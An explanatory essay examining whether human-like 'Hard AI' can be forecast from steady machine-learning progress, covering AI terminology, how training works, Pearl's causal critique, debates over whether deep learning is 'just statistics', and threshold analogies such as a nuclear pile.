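# Can the arrival of human-like "Hard AI" be predicted from gradual progress in machine learning?

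## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. Most AI today is machine learning, in which engineers run a procedure that adjusts a program until it fits a large body of examples, rather than writing out the rules of a task. These systems have improved fairly steadily for more than a decade, and forecasters extrapolate from that improvement to estimate when machines will match human beings. Some writers think this is a mistake. They argue that Hard AI, a machine with human-like perception and thought, would be a different kind of thing from these systems, so measuring their progress is little help in predicting when it will arrive.

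George V. Neville-Neil, an engineer who works on networking and operating systems, gave a plain and rather grumpy version of this view in *The Chess Player who Couldn't Pass the Salt* (2016), a column he wrote as Kode Vicious for the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine *Queue*. A reader whose managers were considering a "Soft AI" product for analyzing sales data had looked inside it and found ordinary analytical models under a slick interface. Neville-Neil replied that this is what one should expect.

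Neville-Neil's main example was chess. Researchers once treated the game as a proxy for intelligence, partly because a programmer can write its rules as code. By the late 1990s the purpose-built computer Deep Blue was beating the best human players, and by 2016 a phone could beat a grandmaster. Neville-Neil denied that any of these machines was intelligent. He argued that chess tests only skill at chess, and he doubted that anyone would call a person intelligent who could beat a grandmaster but could not pass the salt when asked. He took the same view of voice assistants such as Siri, which recognize words by applying statistics to models of sound, discard the superfluous ones and send the rest to a search system. He attributed all this progress to fifty years of better electronics and "a small set of improvements in applying statistics to very large data sets". He concluded that much work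 remained before a robot could pass the salt or explain whether salt suits a particular food.

Ten years later, any chatbot can explain what salt does to a slug, which is one half of that test. Results are more mixed on the other half, passing the salt, which takes eyes, hands and some sense of what the person across the table wants.

### Three pairs of words

Neville-Neil wrote of soft and hard AI, "or weak and strong, or narrow and general, etc." The choice among these pairs matters because each makes a different distinction, though Neville-Neil wrote as if it hardly did.

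The terms "hard AI" and "soft AI" describe methods. *Hard AI vs. Soft AI*, a teaching slide from Middlesex University, defines hard AI as "doing it the way people do" and soft AI as "doing anything that works". A companion slide, *Soft AI vs. Hard AI*, gives Google search as an example of soft AI and ACT-R, a program that models the steps of human thought, as an example of hard AI. The lecturer preferred hard AI, arguing that soft solutions are brittle and do not extend beyond the problem at hand, and doubted that "the big data approach" would be enough. The lecturer also admitted that we don't know how people do it, which is a difficulty for hard AI. ACT-R copies some of human thinking, while hard AI in the full sense would have human-like perception and thought as a whole.

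The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" concern minds. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He argued against it with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The man's written answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough by itself for understanding.

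Searle used "weak AI" to mean only that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, but the term's meaning has since changed. In the textbook chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define weak AI as the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and strong AI as the hypothesis that such machines would actually be thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines the terms in much the same way, and they now usually distinguish behaving as if one had a mind from having one. Russell and Norvig add that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and do not care about the strong one.

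AI is called narrow or general according to the range of tasks it can do. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, an Aalto University course text, gives the standard example of a chess program that can beat any human but cannot recognize a face. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do about the full range of human mental work, whether or not it has a mind. Generality comes in degrees. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems on ten broad mental abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel to replace the division into narrow and general with five levels of generality, the fourth covering most domains of human thought and the fifth covering all of them.

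Even careful people mix up these pairs of terms. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI and contrasted it with "narrow AI". This combined "strong", from the question about minds, with "narrow", from the question about range. *Where We Are*, a set of course notes from Memorial University, says strong AI uses the "same" mechanisms as people and weak AI uses any mechanisms, which is the same distinction as the one between hard and soft AI.

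The example of the chess player who cannot pass the salt illustrates soft AI's narrowness, while the charge that it is only statistics concerns its method. In 2016, moving from the first criticism to the second did little harm, because the statistical systems of the day were all narrow. Today's frontier AI systems are not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, lists recent feats that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch, the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Anyone who still thinks these systems are the wrong kind of thing has to base that objection on how they work.

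### What training does

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes modern machine learning as mainly function approximation. A function takes some numbers in and gives a number out. Suppose an estate agent wants to predict the price of a house from its floor area, and tries the formula

price = *a* × area + *b*.

The numbers *a* and *b* are the formula's parameters. The agent collects data on past sales, measures how far the formula's predictions are from the real prices, and adjusts *a* and *b* to make the gap as small as possible. It then uses the fitted line to predict the price of a house that has not yet sold.

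A neural network is a much longer formula of this sort, made up of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and adds up the results. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total (a common choice turns negative totals into zero) and passes the answer to the next layer. These nonlinear functions allow a network with enough units to come close to almost any function, whereas layers without them would be equivalent to a single straight-line formula. The weights are the parameters. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them (Willison, 2026).

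Training is the search for good values. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind today's chatbots, the task is at first to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network assigns a probability *p* to the piece that really came next, and the procedure computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln *p*.

The loss is about 1.39 if the network gave the right piece a probability of one quarter, about 0.69 if it gave one half, and zero if it gave one. For each parameter, the procedure works out whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, and nudges the parameter that way. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of human writing.

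Learning to predict is only the first stage of training. Genewein and colleagues describe several later stages, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for what it does instead of giving it correct answers to imitate. Over the past year, these later stages have begun to use as much computing power as the first, or more. Developers freeze the model's parameters when training ends, so they don't change in use, though the model can still write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, look things up or run other programs.

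A trend forecast extends a measured series, such as loss or benchmark scores. One example in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, is the length of software task that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a human professional would need. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. If that rate held, agents that can manage a one-hour task today would manage a 32-hour task in 35 months, after five doublings. The review notes that this method "assumes continuity", so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau that would change the trend.

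### The argument in steps

No single author has set out the whole case against predicting Hard AI from gradual progress in machine learning, so the version below is reconstructed from several.

- Premise 1: Current AI is applied statistics. It adjusts the parameters of a function until the function fits data, and then uses the function to predict.
- Premise 2: A human-like mind differs from applied statistics in kind, meaning that the difference is not just more or less of some quantity that both share.
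- Premise 3: More data, better hardware and further tuning yield only differences of degree.
- First conclusion: Hard AI needs a new idea.
- Premise 4: Progress on current methods says little about when that idea will come.
- Second conclusion: The arrival of Hard AI cannot be predicted from the trend, and would look sudden against it.

Neville-Neil asserts premise 1 outright, and his remark about electronics and data comes close to premise 3. Premise 4 does not appear in his column. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have argued for something like premises 2 and 3. The physicist David Deutsch has argued for the first conclusion, on the ground that minds create new explanations and trained systems do not. More recent authors use the term AGI. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural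 networks "regardless of scale". According to *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025), AGI is "fundamentally theory limited", meaning that it requires an understanding of intelligence that we lack and that larger data sets will not supply.

Replacing Hard AI with AGI changes the argument. AGI is defined by what a system can do, which can be measured, at least roughly, and can improve gradually. Someone who defends premise 2 as a claim about AGI therefore has to name something that trained systems will keep failing to do. If Hard AI instead means a mind in Searle's sense, the defender doesn't have to name such a failure, but no test of behavior could show that Hard AI had arrived, and it is hard to see what a forecast of its date would be predicting. The argument is most testable when "human-like" refers to how a system perceives, learns and reasons, because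 that affects what the system can and cannot do.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* uses Searle's thought experiment to argue that neural networks are insufficient for understanding. But Searle's argument applies to every computer program. If he was right, a new algorithm alone would not give a computer a mind, and anyone building a mind would have to reproduce the causal powers of the brain. Anyone who hopes that the new idea will be a better program therefore needs other support for premise 2.

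Premise 4 is reasonably safe, but only on the unstated condition that people search for the new idea without help from current AI. If AI systems become good researchers, progress on current methods will bring the new idea closer, and the trend in that progress will be evidence of how close it is. Sarma and colleagues report the skeptics' reply that present architectures may be unable to invent their replacements. That is an additional claim, which premises 1 to 3 do not include.

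### Three forecasts and a rival

The premises don't include a date. People who accept them, or similar ones, have reached three different expectations by adding an assumption of their own.

Neville-Neil thought Hard AI was far off. He gave no year, but he thought that people understand their own intelligence poorly and that computer scientists had hardly begun on the problem. Sarma and colleagues report that the more skeptical of those who expect a new paradigm (a method whose basic learning algorithm differs from that of current LLMs) give dates in the 2050s or later. People who expect so long a wait are assuming that large ideas come slowly, as well as that a new one is needed. The first assumption does not follow from the second, and not everyone who expects a new paradigm shares it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks LLMs cannot reach human level, said in 2024 that getting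 there would take "several years if not a decade", and that it might take much longer.

Genewein and colleagues decline to date the arrival of a completely novel architecture or optimization procedure, calling true paradigm shifts in AI "near impossible" to predict. But they do not fully accept the argument. They report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach is insufficient for AGI, but they class many of the missing pieces, such as better memory and the ability to keep learning after training, as evolutions of the current paradigm that large research teams are already working on.

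The third expectation is that Hard AI will arrive abruptly, with little warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes defends a version in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or months, using very little computing power. This version also assumes that the right idea is the only major thing missing, so little holds the system back once someone has it. That is a stronger claim than the second conclusion, under which Hard AI would look sudden only to someone watching the trend, since its inventors might have worked on it for twenty years.

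The rival view is that current methods lead gradually to Hard AI. Sarma and colleagues name Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as an example of those who expect scaling to be enough. In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Supporters of this view point out that performance has improved predictably with computing power and data over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason for the pattern to fail at any particular size. They take the breadth of large models' abilities as a sign that training has captured something general about intelligence. On this view, either premise 2 or premise 3 is false, and extending the trend is the natural way to forecast Hard AI. However, supporters usually predict a level of ability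 and tend to leave open whether a system at that level would also think as people do.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a position between the two. It accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how large a change that would be. Its author lists the landmarks that led to today's LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, networks of several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design that LLMs use) in 2017, chatbots tuned on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning before an answer in 2024. A future AGI might branch off from this line early or late, though the author expects it to use neural networks at least, since the brain is one. If the missing idea is as large as the neural network itself, the list is no useful guide to when it will arrive. Ideas more like the later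 entries have come more often, with four between 2010 and 2024.

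## Is deep learning applied statistics?

The estate agent who fitted a line to house prices was doing statistics. Premise 1 holds that a chatbot is the same sort of thing as that line, only larger. To check this, we can go step by step from the line to the chatbot and see whether anything besides size changes.

### From a line to a language model

Statisticians have fitted lines since the early 1800s, usually by squaring each gap between prediction and outcome and choosing the parameters that make the total smallest. Suppose the agent now wants to predict whether a house will sell within a month. A straight line is a poor tool for this, since for a large enough house it would give a probability above 1. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine and economics, computes a score with the same kind of formula and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

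*z* = *a* × area + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. If the formula gave a house a 0.88 probability of selling and it sold, the penalty is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If it did not sell, the probability of that outcome was only 0.12, so the penalty is −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. As before, fitting means making the total penalty over past sales as small as possible.

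Logistic regression can only weigh and add up the inputs it gets. If large houses sell quickly near a school and slowly elsewhere, a statistician has to notice this and supply a column of data that combines size with distance from the school. In a many-layered network, the earlier layers compute such combinations, and the last layer in effect performs logistic regression on the results. Training adjusts all the layers together, so nobody has to think of the combinations beforehand. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild points out in *The New Associationism* (2026) that people also use gradient descent, the training procedure, for linear regression. Deep learning is distinctive in the class of functions it fits.

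A language model chooses among many thousands of possible next pieces of text instead of between "sold" and "not sold". Its last layer gives each piece a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. With only two options, this is logistic regression. The penalty is also the same, −ln *p*. If the word after "please pass the" is "salt", and training raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty falls from 1.61 to 0.69. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this penalty over the training text.

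Because the loss uses a logarithm, adding losses is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives the whole phrase their product, 0.01. The three losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, and they add up to 4.61, which is −ln 0.01. The parameters with the lowest total loss therefore make the training text as a whole most probable. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes this objective as maximum-likelihood estimation, a method that has been in statistics textbooks for about a century.

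So the first stage of training is literally statistics, but that doesn't mean the model is a table of word counts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences, so almost any long passage is new, and no one could have counted what usually follows it. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) describes the result of this stage as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context. For that approximation to work on new passages, the network has to generalize, and the loss formula does not specify how it should do so.

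### Functions and models

The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, distinguished two ways of building AI. In the model-based approach, a program represents knowledge, such as facts about dogs and hats, and reasons with it to work out what is in a picture. In the function-based approach, engineers fit a function that maps the pixels directly to the answer.

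Darwiche illustrated the difference between fitting a function and modeling a mechanism with a device in which air blown into a balloon raises a lever. Enough measurements of air and lever height will yield a function that predicts one from the other. But the function cannot predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon, because it does not capture the mechanism, as a model of the device would.

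Darwiche found it remarkable that deep learning had reproduced so many abilities that look like cognition through plain function fitting. He also thought the phrase "curve fitting" understated the rich structure of the functions in deep networks. He granted that every behavior, intelligent or not, can be written as a function from inputs to outputs. This matters a good deal for premise 1, because it means that calling a system a fitted function does not rule out any behavior. For Darwiche, the open questions were whether the function for a given ability is compact enough to store and evaluate, and whether engineers can find it from data.

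He wrote that whether the techniques are statistical does not affect how much credit they deserve, but it does matter for "forecasting what may happen next". If the recent successes came from picking tasks whose functions happen to be simple, we can infer little from them about tasks whose functions are not.

### What observation cannot settle

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, made a harsher and more exact charge. Deep learning's achievements, he said in an interview quoted by SiliconANGLE (2018), amount to "just fitting a curve to data", and its practitioners are stuck at the level of associations. The charge rests on a division of questions into three levels, for which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives medical examples:

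- Association, P(*Y* | *X* = *x*), is about what seeing *X* tells us about *Y*. What does a symptom tell us about the disease?
- Intervention, P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)), is about what happens to *Y* if someone sets *X*. If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- Counterfactual, P(*Y*ₓ | *X* = *x*′, *Y* = *y*′), is about what would have happened to *Y* under a different *X*, given what did happen. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

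Pearl argues that data from one level are not, in general, enough to answer questions at a higher one. To see why, let *X* and *Y* be two warning lights on a machine, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Each light is on half the time, and the two agree 80% of the time. In 100 glances at the panel, one would expect to see both lights on 40 times, both off 40 times, only *X* on 10 times and only *Y* on 10 times. When *X* is on, *Y* is also on in 40 cases out of 50, or 80%.

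Two different machines would produce this record. In one, *X* controls *Y* through a faulty relay that reverses the signal 20% of the time. In the other, *Y* controls *X* through the same kind of relay. Suppose an engineer switches *X* on by hand. If *X* causes *Y*, then *Y* will be on in 80% of cases. If *Y* causes *X*, the switch has no effect on *Y*, which will be on in 50% of cases, as before. A network trained on the readings would learn the same 80% figure for either machine, and a trillion more readings would not show which machine they came from, but switching *X* on by hand fifty times almost certainly would.

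Even flipping the switch leaves counterfactual questions open. Suppose *X* causes *Y* and both lights are on. Would *Y* have been on if *X* had been off? If the relay reverses the signal 20% of the time, it did not reverse it on this occasion, so *Y* would have been off. But another relay might pass the signal on unchanged 60% of the time and otherwise set *Y* by a coin toss. Flipping the switch gives the same percentages for both relays, but with the coin-tossing relay there is a one in four chance that *Y* would have been on anyway.

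*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes from results like these that any system trained only on observational data is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", and that any causal reasoning it appears to do must come from regularities in the training data. The paper counts virtually all current LLMs among such systems.

The mathematics is right, but the conclusion about LLMs does not follow. The theorem is about readings of *X* and *Y*, whereas LLMs are trained on text, which can include reports of what happened when somebody flipped the switch. A maintenance log which records that *Y* came on 26 times out of 50 contains the answer to the interventional question, and a model can learn from it as it does from any other text. Human writing contains many such reports, from clinical trials to recipes.

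Pearl himself came to accept this. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Dana Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI programs were still at the level of association, as the two had written in a 2018 book. Pearl answered that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had tried ChatGPT on an example from the book, in which two riflemen fire on a captain's signal and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one rifleman had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT explained that the other shot would have killed him, and Pearl graded the answer A+.

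Pearl told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model, so it would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. In January 2026, according to a summary of his interview on Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he still held that AGI requires breakthroughs in causal reasoning that more data and computing power cannot supply. The philosophers Wu and Yu conclude in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that LLMs have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, though they think his theory of causation is still valuable.

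That seems too generous to LLMs if it means that they reason about causes in the way Pearl's theory describes. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reports that methods built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced correct causal arguments with high probability and beat the best earlier methods. A model could get such results by understanding causes well or by remembering what people have written about them. *TRACE* (2026) makes a more careful case than the claim that LLMs are provably restricted. It allows that models may have some causal structure inside, and argues only that the training objective "neither requires nor certifies" it. This is true, and it is a reason to examine the models, but it doesn't predict what anyone will find.

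A different reply to Pearl is that trained systems can intervene in the world themselves. The forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* points out that a learner that acts and then processes the results has data about interventions. Pearl agreed up to a point, and placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a chess program can discover that one move wins more often than another, but can infer nothing about a third move it has not tried. This is true of a program that keeps a separate record for each move, but less true of a neural network. Most chess games soon reach a position the network has never seen, so it has to estimate the value of new positions, though its estimates are not guaranteed to be right.

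The theorem also applies to people. A brilliant engineer with only the record of the two lights could not work out which one controls the other. She would have to flip the switch or ask someone who had. The theorem therefore separates learners who can only watch from those who can act or be told, but premise 2 needs it to separate statistics from minds.

### Where the label stops fitting

In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper describes running a raw text predictor on a laptop. She gave it a question about who was president in 1880, and it continued with an invented piece of political history. Piper admits that the model was weak. But the behavior is reasonable for a text predictor, since such a question is probably followed more often by further information than by a bare name. Today's chatbots answer the question because their developers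 trained them to do more than predict text.

"Fitting data" describes reinforcement learning less well than it describes text prediction. Suppose 90% of the people who write about a certain kind of problem use a method that fails, and 10% use one that works. A model trained only to predict text does best by giving the two methods probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Rewarding correct answers pushes the probability of the working method toward 1. This training still adjusts parameters to improve a number, but the resulting probabilities no longer estimate how often anything occurs in a body of data.

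The label "applied statistics" can be stretched to cover reinforcement learning. Rothschild argues that much of reinforcement learning has prediction at its core. A system learning chess gets one signal, win or lose, at the end of a long game, which gives little guidance about any particular move. So the system is trained to predict how promising each position is, using its own later estimates as the correct answers for its earlier ones. But Rothschild warns that almost any learning problem can be described as supervised learning in some trivial sense. He thinks the interesting discovery is that so many problems can be recast in a form that current networks can solve.

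Systems that use search are even harder to describe as applied statistics, because programmers write the search procedure rather than fitting it to data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, combined fitted neural networks with older techniques, including a search through possible moves and replies. Darwiche refused to call it a neural network for that reason.

Current chatbots also run inside larger programs. Lin describes how the model can output a request to search a database or run code, which the surrounding software carries out before adding the result to the model's next input. Each call to the model is still next-token prediction. But if the model multiplies two twelve-digit numbers by writing a short program for the software to run, the product comes from arithmetic, and statistics explains at most why the model wrote that program.

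A critic of LLMs on a World Science Festival panel said that most of the progress of the last couple of years had come from the "harness" around the model, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and that this harness "is really symbolic AI". The critic was arguing against the idea that scaling is enough. If the critic is right, premise 1 is false of the products people use, though it might still be true of the networks inside them. A critic cannot easily claim both that these systems are only statistics and that their recent gains came from symbolic AI.

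### How a system learned and what it learned

The objection that neural networks only do statistics is older than LLMs. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn complained that neural networks treat learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". They contrasted this with the idea that some learning is theory construction, in which the learner frames hypotheses and tests them against evidence. Rothschild, who quotes them, replies that testing hypotheses against evidence is itself partly statistical. Bayesian models of the mind, for example, are thoroughly statistical, but they usually start from a complete list of hypotheses stated in symbols, which neural networks don't need.

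Rothschild does find a narrower difference between deep learning and theory construction. Gradient descent scores a system on one example after another and adjusts it a little each time, whereas theory construction accepts or rejects whole hypotheses. Scoring by example has turned out to be far more powerful than Fodor and Pylyshyn expected, but Rothschild notes that deep networks trained on observations of physical systems do not recover Newton's laws, even with plenty of data.

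This account concerns how networks learn, and Rothschild insists that what they do after training is a separate question. A model working through a hard problem step by step is not adjusting its parameters. "What associationist training produces, however, is not itself associationist," he writes. Associationism is the view that learning consists in gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. A system could learn to frame and test hypotheses by slowly fitting its parameters to data, and then use that ability within a single conversation.

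In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander objects to the whole "just statistics" literature by distinguishing what shaped a system from how the system works. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a math problem is not thinking about sex. At a lower level, Alexander says, the brain learns by predicting what its senses will deliver next. A child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once she has learned it, she simply adds. Alexander argues that next-token prediction likewise explains how an AI's internal machinery came about, and that this machinery may be anything that predicts well. He cites interpretability work on how Claude places line breaks, which found manipulations of geometric shapes rather than a table of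 frequencies.

This is correct as a point of logic. A student who fits a curve to the times and distances of falling stones may find Galileo's law, and it is still a law even though it came from curve fitting. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise holds that we can learn little from the training objective about how a model does its task.

Training may tell us more than a "little," however. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predates Alexander's essay but contains a serious answer to it. Cognitive scientists have learned a great deal about people by asking what problems human minds developed to solve, and the paper argues for studying LLMs in the same way. LLMs were trained to predict the next word of internet text, and a mismatch between that problem and the task at hand can have significant consequences. Alexander's own analogy supports this. A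 biologist who ignored reproduction would fail to explain a good deal of human behavior, even though people don't think about reproduction while they do algebra.

There is also direct evidence that trained models reflect word statistics. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes earlier work on a small version of GPT-2. During training, the model's probabilities tracked the frequencies of single words most closely at first, then of pairs, then of longer sequences up to at least five words. Another study found that simple rules based on such sequences could reproduce a model's top prediction in up to 68–79% of cases. That is a large share, but the researcher chose the best rule for each word already knowing the model's answer. Matching the easy three quarters of predictions may also reveal little about the rest, where one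 would expect to find any reasoning.

Alexander's comparison with the brain is the weaker half of his case. He treats it as settled that people are predictors of sense data. Rothschild finds the parallel suggestive, but says only that theories of the brain as a predictor give its learning a similar structure, and concedes that these theories are disputed. Nair and Phillips (2026) argue in *Across the Levels of Analysis* that explaining prediction in humans takes more than probabilities estimated by a machine. However, the objection to premise 1 rests only on the difference between a training method and its product, which would exist even if brains worked entirely differently.

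For the same reason, we can't assume that training produces a good model. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that fitting a distribution does not by itself identify the mechanism that produced it, and that the next-token objective contains no term for searching through candidate mechanisms. A network may find the mechanism anyway, or it may find something that works only on cases like those in its training data. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that attempts to show from an LLM's causal history that it has no mental states have force but are not decisive, and that they tend to assume what they set out to prove.

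The argument against forecasting Hard AI is valid only if "applied statistics" means the same thing in premise 1 and premise 2. If it means the training procedure, premise 1 is true of the first stage of an LLM's training and arguable for the later ones. But premise 2 then has to hold that no function found by fitting could amount to a human-like mind, whatever the function computes, and nothing in the mathematics of fitting supports a claim that broad. If "applied statistics" instead means what the trained network computes, premise 2 is much easier to believe, since few people think a table of word frequencies could have a mind. But premise 1 is then a claim about what particular networks compute internally, and the formula for the loss is very weak evidence for it.

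## What a difference in kind is, and whether gradual change can produce one

According to premises 2 and 3, a human-like mind differs from applied statistics in kind, while more data, better hardware and further tuning yield only differences of degree. The first conclusion, that Hard AI needs a new idea, follows only if we assume that differences of degree never add up to a difference in kind. Water is a counterexample, because gradual cooling eventually freezes it, though the assumption sounds nearly true by definition. The argument also depends on what "a difference in kind" means, and people in this debate use the phrase in at least four ways.

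### Four senses

- A threshold in behavior. On one side of some value of a quantity, a system does something that it does not do at all on the other. Water at 1°C flows, and ice at −1°C does not.
- A different mechanism. Two systems get the same results by different means. Asked for 7 × 8, one pupil remembers a table and another adds up eight sevens.
- Universality. One system can do everything in some class of tasks and the other cannot. Someone with an unlimited supply of 4-cent and 6-cent stamps can make up any even amount of postage from 4 cents upward, but no odd amount, however many stamps they use. Adding a 1-cent stamp to the range makes every amount possible.
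- Conscious experience. Being one of the systems feels like something from the inside, and being the other does not.

A forecast is only useful if people can later agree on whether it came true. If the threshold is a behavior, a forecaster can name the behavior and wait to see whether it occurs. For example, a forecaster could predict that by 2035 a robot will pass the salt when a stranger asks for it, in a kitchen the robot has never seen.

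A difference in mechanism is harder to check, because an ordinary exam can miss it. A pupil who has memorized the times table and a pupil who adds repeatedly both answer 56 to 7 × 8. But if the table stopped at 12, only the pupil who adds can work out 7 × 23, so a different question can reveal the difference. With neural networks, researchers can also inspect the internal workings directly. A forecast can use this sense of "kind" if it names the mechanism and the test for it beforehand.

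A single failure refutes a claim of universality, but no number of successes proves it. For the stamps there is a short proof, and nobody has anything like that for a mind. David Deutsch, who holds that people are universal in their ability to create explanations, accepts this consequence. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he rejected a test for AGI proposed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, saying that nobody can test for AGI as they would test software. We know that people are general intelligences, he said, "by telling their story". He may be right, but two people can read the same story and disagree about what it proves, so it is a poor way to settle a forecast.

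Conscious experience is the worst of the four for this purpose. As with Searle's strong AI, no test of behavior can settle whether a machine has it. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch argued that developers could easily write a program that passes the mirror test, in which an animal uses a mirror to learn something about itself. He thought nobody had bothered because the ability is trivial and fairly useless, though he did think the problem of subjective sensation is closely connected with the problem of AGI. There is no agreed way to detect sensation, so a prediction that a conscious machine will exist by 2040 could be true without anyone being able to confirm it.

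A difference in kind in this sense also doesn't imply that gradual change can't produce it. For example, an anesthetist can gradually increase the dose of a drug until a patient who was having experiences no longer has any.

### Neutrons and graphite

The standard counterexample to the inference, besides freezing water, is a nuclear pile. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. After *n* generations, each original neutron has turned into an average of

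*N* = *k*ⁿ.

If *k* is 1.01, *N* is about 21,000 after 1,000 generations. If *k* is 0.99, *N* is about 1/23,000, and the reaction has in effect died out. The neutrons are the same in both cases, but the 2% difference in *k* determines whether the material is a reactor or an inert heap.

Builders can raise *k* by making the pile bigger. Neutrons escape through the surface, and a big pile has less surface for its volume. If *P* is the share of neutrons that do not escape, and *k*∞ is the value that *k* would have in a pile of infinite size, then

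*k* = *k*∞ × *P*.

As the pile grows, *P* approaches 1. Suppose two teams build piles from different materials, one with a *k*∞ of 1.05 and the other with 0.95.

| Share of neutrons kept (*P*) | *k* if *k*∞ = 1.05 | *k* if *k*∞ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.855 |
| 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.903 |
| 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.94 |

For most of the work, both teams see *k* rise with each new layer, but neither pile can sustain a reaction. Eventually one pile starts up, while the other never will, even if its builders use all the uranium on Earth. The difference is due to their materials. Natural uranium by itself has a *k*∞ below 1, but *k*∞ can exceed 1 if the builders set it among blocks of pure graphite, which slow the neutrons and so make them better at splitting nuclei.

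So a difference in kind rules out arrival by degrees only if the path being followed never crosses the threshold. This is true of only some paths, and we can't find out which ones just by knowing that a reactor differs in kind from a heap of metal. For AI, premise 3 must mean that more data, better hardware and further tuning would never cross the threshold to human-like thought, however far developers took them. That claim is about one particular path and needs its own evidence.

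The pile also shows that a threshold can be predicted before it is reached. If a steady source feeds neutrons into a pile below the threshold, the neutron count settles at a level proportional to 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *k*). The sum is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Its reciprocal, 1 − *k*, falls toward zero as the pile nears the threshold, so a builder can predict the threshold by plotting the reciprocal of the count. The physicists who built the first pile, in Chicago in 1942, used this kind of measurement to predict which layer would start the reaction. They could do this because they knew from theory what to plot. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting an LLM's loss to human-like thought.

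### Trees and skyscrapers

One well-known analogy describes progress that never reaches its goal. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims of progress in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Each branch brings the monkey closer, but at the top of a 100-meter tree it has covered about one part in 3.8 million of the distance and can climb no further.

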